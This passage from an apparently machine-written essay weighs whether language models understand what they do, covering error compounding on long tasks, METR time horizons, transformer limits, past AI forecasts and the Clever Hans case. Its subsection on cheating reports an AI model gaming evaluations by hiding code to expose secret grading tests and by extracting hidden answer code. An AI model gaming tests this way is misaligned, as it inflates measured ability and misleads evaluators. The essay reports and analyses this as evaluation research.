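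The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a small, constant error rate would therefore go from usually succeeding to almost always failing after a few more disks are added, so the sudden collapse doesn't show that the model lacks the method. If the models already knew the method but failed to carry it out, that would also explain why supplying it made no difference.

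However, a constant error rate doesn't fully explain when mistakes happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. If each move carried the same risk, the number of disks would not affect how soon the first mistake tended to come.

Lawsen's other main objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. No one may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers counted every such case as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and states that, with a boat for k people, the puzzle is solvable only if k ≥ 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs.

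Those cases should not have been in the test, but Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. It was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger river puzzles. If so, the models relied partly on familiarity with a puzzle, and this failure is better evidence of a limit on reasoning than their collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

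Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model might reproduce it from memory. Still, a person who could write it would seem to understand the puzzle, even if they couldn't list all 32,767 moves without a mistake. An agent that can run its own program doesn't need to list the moves itself.

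### The same steps inside a longer task

If a step's difficulty depended only on the step itself, the first half of a long task would be as easy as the same steps given as a separate task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to start with a number, multiply it by a given number, add another, and repeat this with new numbers. It could reason before it answered. Each 24-step task was also the first half of a 48-step task.

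In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when it continued to step 48. Accuracy also dropped in three more experiments with new problems. One of these used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks twice as long. Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the input, and asking for more answers had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

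The compounding formula can therefore be too pessimistic, because it leaves out the mistakes that a model corrects, or too optimistic, because it leaves out how a longer task can make errors more likely at every step. Zhao's models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

### Ord's constant rate of failure

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a person would need. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then

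S(t) = (½)^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. It explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought that such a pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

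The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

Ord's model, which assumes a constant rate of failure, predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's estimates show a larger gap. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 138 minutes, for which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, raised the 50% horizon to 214 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 117 to 480. Ord's model would then give 69 minutes at 80%, but METR's estimate was 32. METR's 2025 paper also found a larger gap in other AIs, with 80% horizons generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

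Agents thus do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts from their 50% horizon, and better on long ones. Hamilton (2026) described this with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t / c)ᵏ)

Here c sets the time scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. With k = 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15, which happens to match METR's revised figures for GPT-5.

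This does not necessarily mean that an agent that gets through the first few minutes has understood the task and is unlikely to fail later, though Hamilton suggests that people do something like this, and do it better than machines. The same curve can arise even if the agent's risk of failure never falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The two rates are close because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length, so almost all its successes are on easy ones.

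Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that curves of this type cannot rule it out. The curves are even compatible with a risk that *rises* during each task. Running each task several times provides more information, because if an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao describes another 2026 analysis that used METR's repeated runs this way and estimated that the risk does rise. But that estimate assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which was false in Zhao's experiments.

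The comparison with people has the same weakness. METR's human results combine people of different abilities, and Ord noted that such a mixture could by itself make their success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the curves don't establish this. The curves also don't establish how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. Hamilton's curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does, but according to Ord it puts that length at only one-twentieth of what METR's curve gives.

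### Working from a limited memory

Someone who spends months on a project comes to know it in a way that notes can't fully convey. A language model has two kinds of memory, and neither works like this. Its weights hold what it learned in training, but they normally don't change while it works. Its context is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the results of its actions and its own earlier output. The context can be very large, but it has a limit.

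*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a model has no hidden "mind state" with places for a person, an object or a strategy. A plan can therefore guide the later parts of a task only if the model can recover it from the text so far. This is easy if the model wrote the plan down, and harder if it has to infer the plan from half-finished work.

When a task outgrows the context, some text has to be removed. The software around the model may drop the oldest text or have the model replace it with a summary. Losses compound with repeated summarising. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a certain detail, the detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries in a row. Notes saved in a file don't lose detail this way, but the agent has to recognise what is worth recording and, later, when it needs to look something up.

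A larger context would reduce these losses but not remove the problem. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a long history made smaller models less accurate even when it contained no mistakes, and Zhao's models did worse when their input included numbers they did not need yet. Deleting history can help, as it did in the adding task, but there the model needed only the current total. In a large software project, it is hard to tell which details will matter in a week.

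An agent can also learn from its context during a task. If the text contains worked examples or a record of what has failed, the model can use them, which researchers call in-context learning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is the harmful side of the same ability. Lessons in the agent's notes can improve all its later work, but may mislead it each time it reads them if they are wrong. The agent loses what it learns this way once the text is removed, unless someone trains the model on it.

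A model could understand what is in front of it and still struggle with a long task. People with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and solve a problem while forming few lasting memories, but they have much more trouble building up an understanding over months. A model with fixed weights has a similar limitation, though it can read its notes far faster than a person could. Some researchers are trying to remove this limitation with test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights while in use. But new learning can damage old abilities, and a mistake in the weights is much harder to find and delete than a mistake in its notes.

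## How long a task current systems can finish

Agents now finish some tasks that would take a person days, despite compounding errors and limited memory. METR's time horizons are the best-known estimates of how long such tasks can be.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one expert one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times from people, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

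The model then attempts each task six times through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. In Chen and colleagues' terms, METR is testing an embedded system. A program scores each run, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which runs from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

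P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which P(t) is 0.8. METR's revised horizons for GPT-5, 214 minutes at 50% and 32 minutes at 80%, imply that b is about 0.73. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will complete 90% of ten-minute tasks, 72% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks.

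These percentages average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand agents could do one each. The horizon is also not the length of time an agent can run, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do.

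A two-hour horizon describes how an AI does on METR's tasks, not on everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people who set the times had no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

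### From minutes to a work week

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the leading system's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows how it rose between March 2023 and February 2026. The first four rows come from METR's revised estimates of January 2026, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
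|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and she thought her prediction was much too low.

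*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, which would turn Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours into 53 hours a year later, so the two reported figures are at least consistent with each other.

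The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to *Understanding AI*, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could show the upper limit of its ability. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite estimated to take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five.

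The estimated horizon depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks were probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

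A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long the task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily each time the length doubles. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't inflate the more recent growth.

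### When the model cheats

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than all of these. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

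A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a model seems to succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks but cheated in half of those successes, and that its curve has the same slope as GPT-5's. If the cheating runs count as successes, its 50% horizon is about 107 hours. If they count as failures, its success rate on 16-hour tasks is 40% and its horizon is nine hours. If METR discarded them, 40 of every 60 remaining runs would be successes and the horizon would be 41 hours. The curve is so flat that a moderate change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon.

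None of these answers is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, or might have cheated because it couldn't.

### Tests of judgment

METR's November update also included two tests that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

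Accounts of the first test are harder to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both of Newsroom America's statements could be true if a design can pass without being one that METR would want to use. In that case, the models have improved a good deal in a year but have not yet produced anything of practical value to METR.

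Philosophical arguments are relevant to a study of AI research because researchers constantly have to judge arguments that no experiment has settled, such as whether a proposed safety method would still work on a more capable model. METR had used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). One of the evaluation's five tasks drew on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, with results ranked by training time.

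The weaknesses also appear within longer projects. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

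These tests complement the time-horizon suite because they don't share its bias towards tidy problems, but they are less precise. Experts may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, and a model may lose marks on philosophical arguments because its standards differ from those of the people it is compared with. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

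### Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

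Systems that can do such tasks may not do them dependably. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined where its agents still performed unevenly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Newsroom America adds that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

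Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a similar result from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, which tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons from real use inside OpenAI and Google, which published its data with its model Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimates that the best model of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by the benchmark method, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal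 figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A test that a machine can mark must use clear-cut problems, so it leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence should change accordingly.

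In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that his benchmark figures are not METR's own measurements. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours. The conversion matters more for his larger ratios. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, as METR found in 2025, their 80% horizon should be about seven to ten hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so METR's reported figures support Naam's smaller ratio but not his ratio of 133.

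Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. This is hard to check because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. But such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves.

The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible. Employees may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or to run an experiment without the necessary access. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this would make the 80% horizon almost seven times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 40% shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap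 that Naam reports.

OpenAI's figures show some sign of this. Its agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, but Naam's numbers imply that they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The longer tasks are 10 to 20 times the length of the shorter ones, compared with about seven times for GPT-5 on METR's suite. So the agents must also fail quite often on short tasks, for reasons that have little to do with length. At a 50% success rate, METR's work week is only 10 to 20 times as long as OpenAI's two to four hours.

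The hours may also not be comparable. METR's hours are based on people new to the project, while an AI company's researchers know their own code. A job that takes a researcher 15 minutes might take a newcomer a morning. Employees also choose what to delegate. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so a success rate over time compares earlier agents on easier work with later agents on harder work.

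Naam is still right that a work-week horizon does not guarantee that a system can finish a week of ordinary work. Hong's results and OpenAI's own comparison also support this, without relying on Naam's conversion. The size of the gap between measured horizons and ordinary work is much less certain than its existence.

### Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

Success on a long task is fairly easy to interpret, but failure is harder because an agent can fail for many reasons. An agent that spends the equivalent of a week debugging an unfamiliar system has to use what it learns from each failed repair to choose the next one. If it does this without cheating, then on an ability-based account of understanding, it understands a good deal about the system.

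Limited memory plausibly explains failures on work that exceeds the model's context, but it can't explain failures on jobs that take a person 12 minutes or poor ratings of a philosophical argument that fits on a page. Compounding errors don't explain these well either, since there are few steps in which errors could build up.

Many of the failures on short tasks could come from missing information. An employee who asks for a small change knows which version of the program matters and what a colleague tried last month, and seldom writes all of it down. A competent programmer new to the project might also get it wrong from the same message, and we would blame their unfamiliarity with the project rather than their understanding of programming. METR's self-contained tasks remove this problem, which may be one reason agents do better on them. A fair comparison would give a new employee and an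 agent the same written request.

Unreliability alone doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5 completes some tasks and fails others. If it did, GPT-5 would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task, but near its horizon it did so on only about a third of tasks. It failed another third in all six runs. Six runs are too few to be sure that it could never do those tasks, since an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would still fail all six 53% of the time.

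Models may well have poor judgment about research directions because they lack feedback. Reinforcement learning is hard to use where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as it is with the choice of a research direction. Missing feedback could explain a lack of understanding without making it any less real. A doctor who never found out what happened to any patient, for example, might have a poor sense of which treatments work. The explanation would also suggest that more feedback could help, and the improvement in evaluation design within a year is a reason to think that the models' weakness is not permanent.

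When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by extracting an answer from hidden source code, METR had good reason not to count the run as an honest success, because it wants to know what work the model can do. But the model could hardly have extracted the answer without understanding something about how the test worked, so the same run may be evidence of understanding.

Mythos 5's choice of poor measures of success is the most direct evidence of a gap in understanding. Someone who understands the purpose of an experiment can tell which measurement would answer its question. A model that can't do this lacks part of that understanding, even if all its code runs. Human researchers choose poor measures too, so one model's choices on one task don't show that this failing is specific to machines.

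Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If an agent succeeds after it receives the notes an employee would have, it lacked information. If it succeeds in only some of many identical runs, it lacked reliability. If it still picks the wrong measure on a short task, with a full briefing and several attempts, the most natural explanation is that it doesn't understand the task.

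## How to judge a claim that machines cannot understand something

Mythos 5 fell short on one research task when it chose poor measures of success. Critics often make the much stronger claim that language models *cannot* understand something, however much they improve. That claim covers systems nobody has built yet, so a list of failures can't support it without a reason why the failures will last.

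### What a claimed limit can rest on

Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into two groups. The first is what is set before training, which includes the model's architecture, training data and training task. The second is the trained model's behaviour and internal mechanisms. Arguments that models have limits draw on both groups. In the table, T stands for whatever machines supposedly can't understand.

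| Basis | Form of the argument | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No network of this design can compute X. Understanding T requires computing X. So no such network understands T. | T doesn't require X, or the systems people use can do more than the design in the proof. |
| Training data | The data contain no Y. Understanding T requires Y. So no model trained on them understands T. | A model can infer Y indirectly, or developers add Y to the data. |
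| Training task | Models learn only to predict text. A system can predict text without understanding T. So models don't understand T. | What a system *could* do without understanding, this one may do with it. |
| Observed failures | Models fail test X. Anyone who understood T would pass X. So models don't understand T. | The failure has another cause, or a later model passes. |

An argument from architecture is the strongest kind if it works, because no amount of training can overcome the limit it identifies. Its weak point is often the premise that T requires X, since a mechanism that is enough to solve a problem may not be the only one. For example, some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception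 in humans and machines*, concluded that feedback might not be necessary.

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is an argument from training data, and newer kinds of training have weakened that argument. Anyone who argues this way should say exactly what is missing, so that others can tell when a new system has it.

The argument that a model cannot understand because it was trained to predict text commits the redescription fallacy. To repair the argument, a critic needs evidence about a particular model showing that it predicts text without understanding.

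The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of an observed failure. In a math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Apple researchers found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details. This is good evidence that those models lacked a robust grasp of the problems. To conclude that language models in general can't have such a grasp, a critic would have to trace the failure to something they all share.

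### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Computer scientists have found one limit that does come from a transformer's architecture. Suppose a model reads a list of moves, each of which rearranges five cups in one of 60 permitted ways, and must give the final arrangement immediately. Each layer can process all the moves at the same time, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed. A 32-layer transformer therefore has 32 rounds of work, whether the list contains ten moves or ten thousand.

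The network can save rounds by combining moves in pairs. With eight moves, the first round works out the joint effect of moves 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on. The second round combines these four results into two, and a third combines those into one. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a list of n moves takes about log₂ n rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the network's layers can perform. A standard conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, implies that no method can handle every list in a fixed number of rounds.

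Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes if a transformer can write intermediate tokens before it answers. It can then write down the arrangement after every move. Each new arrangement is easy to compute from just the previous one and the next move, and each written token starts a new pass through all the layers. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model can write.

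| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems solvable in a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| About log₂ n | About 10 | Little more than with none |
| About n | About 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n |
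| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine has just changed. To find the current contents of a memory location, the transformer looks back for the latest change there. The last row of the table comes from the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

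The limit on answering at once applies however a transformer is trained, so better data can't remove it. But it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with 32 layers has enough of them to follow a process like the cups for up to 107 moves, and one with 80 layers for up to 440,000. By these figures, every four extra layers double the number of moves. The limit may therefore never matter for many practical purposes.

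The positive results also have limits. They show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan's small models, for example, failed to learn a search that transformers can carry out. The proofs also assume a slightly idealised transformer, and some of the longer chains would take far too much computation to run.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this limit to predict how trained models would perform. *Ceiling of a Task* defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any system can reach in a fixed number of passes. For long lists of the 60 rearrangements, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that wrote down each arrangement solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased these notes before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance. The same happened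 with larger, openly available reasoning models given the problem in words.

Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence of the limit, because nobody knows the ceiling for those problems. Models trained to reason at length may simply have had little practice answering immediately.

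The theorem therefore limits only what a transformer can do without intermediate steps. Reasoning models routinely write such steps, so the theorem doesn't show that language models can't reason.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1637, René Descartes wrote that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people say to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner note that language models can now converse on almost any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Descartes' claim has failed as a prediction about behaviour, but this doesn't settle whether the models mean anything by their answers.

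In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model might treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as equally remote from English. Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Many linguists went on to hold that no system could learn grammar from data alone. Researchers now test this claim by giving models openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb should be "are" but the nearest noun suggests "is". Modern models favour the right verb in a wide range of such cases. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still made the verb agree with the subject when many words came between them.

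These results count against the claim that grammar can't be learned from data even in principle. They don't refute the separate argument that children need inborn help to learn it, because language models are trained on far more words than any child hears.

Recent forecasts are easier to score because they come with numbers and dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them in October. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the predictions in AI 2027, their own scenario of very rapid progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is a website that grades the "loudest" public predictions.

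| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd, 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
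| AI 2027: figures for progress in 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He had suspected that having new insights would be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, which is a common view of what models can't do. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 10% to 20% can represent as much progress as one from 2% to 4%, because both are doublings.

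In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours and thought it 80% likely that the figure would be below about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. If the work week reported in November means about 40 hours, the result so far is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess. She was right to raise her forecast but may have raised it too far.

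Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for a test of computer security was 20 percentage points too low. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

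All this is a good reason to distrust a claim that models won't pass a particular test soon. It is a weaker reason to expect them to do the work that the test represents, because most of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks or mathematics. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI 2027 implies tasks more than 100 times as long as those that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google, though his comparison has problems too.

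The record is also biased against claims that machines have limits. A prediction that machines will *never* do something can be disproved but not confirmed, so a list of settled "never" predictions will contain only failures, even if many of the open ones are true. The AI Forecast Ledger has a different bias, because it collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

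In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a new task each time AI completes the last one. He recalls that 20 years ago, even conservative computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. The complaint is fair when someone drops a standard only because a machine has met it. But sometimes a success shows that the test was bad, because a system could pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. Critics can answer the complaint by saying in advance what result would change their minds.

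### The horse that seemed to count

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as a thinking animal. He tapped his hoof to answer arithmetic questions, tell the time and identify composers. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 by changing the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. Pfungst couldn't fully suppress these signals even when he tried. Ordinary demonstrations could never have revealed this, because a horse that counts and a horse that reads faces would both give the right answer.

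Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture to AI researchers in 2025. She draws six principles from the study of animals and babies:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
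3. Vary the questions. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and used alphabets in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.
4. Ask what mechanism produced the answer. Many children can recite numbers before they know what quantities the numbers stand for.
5. Separate performance from competence. Babies under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, but they may know that it still exists and be unable to plan the search.
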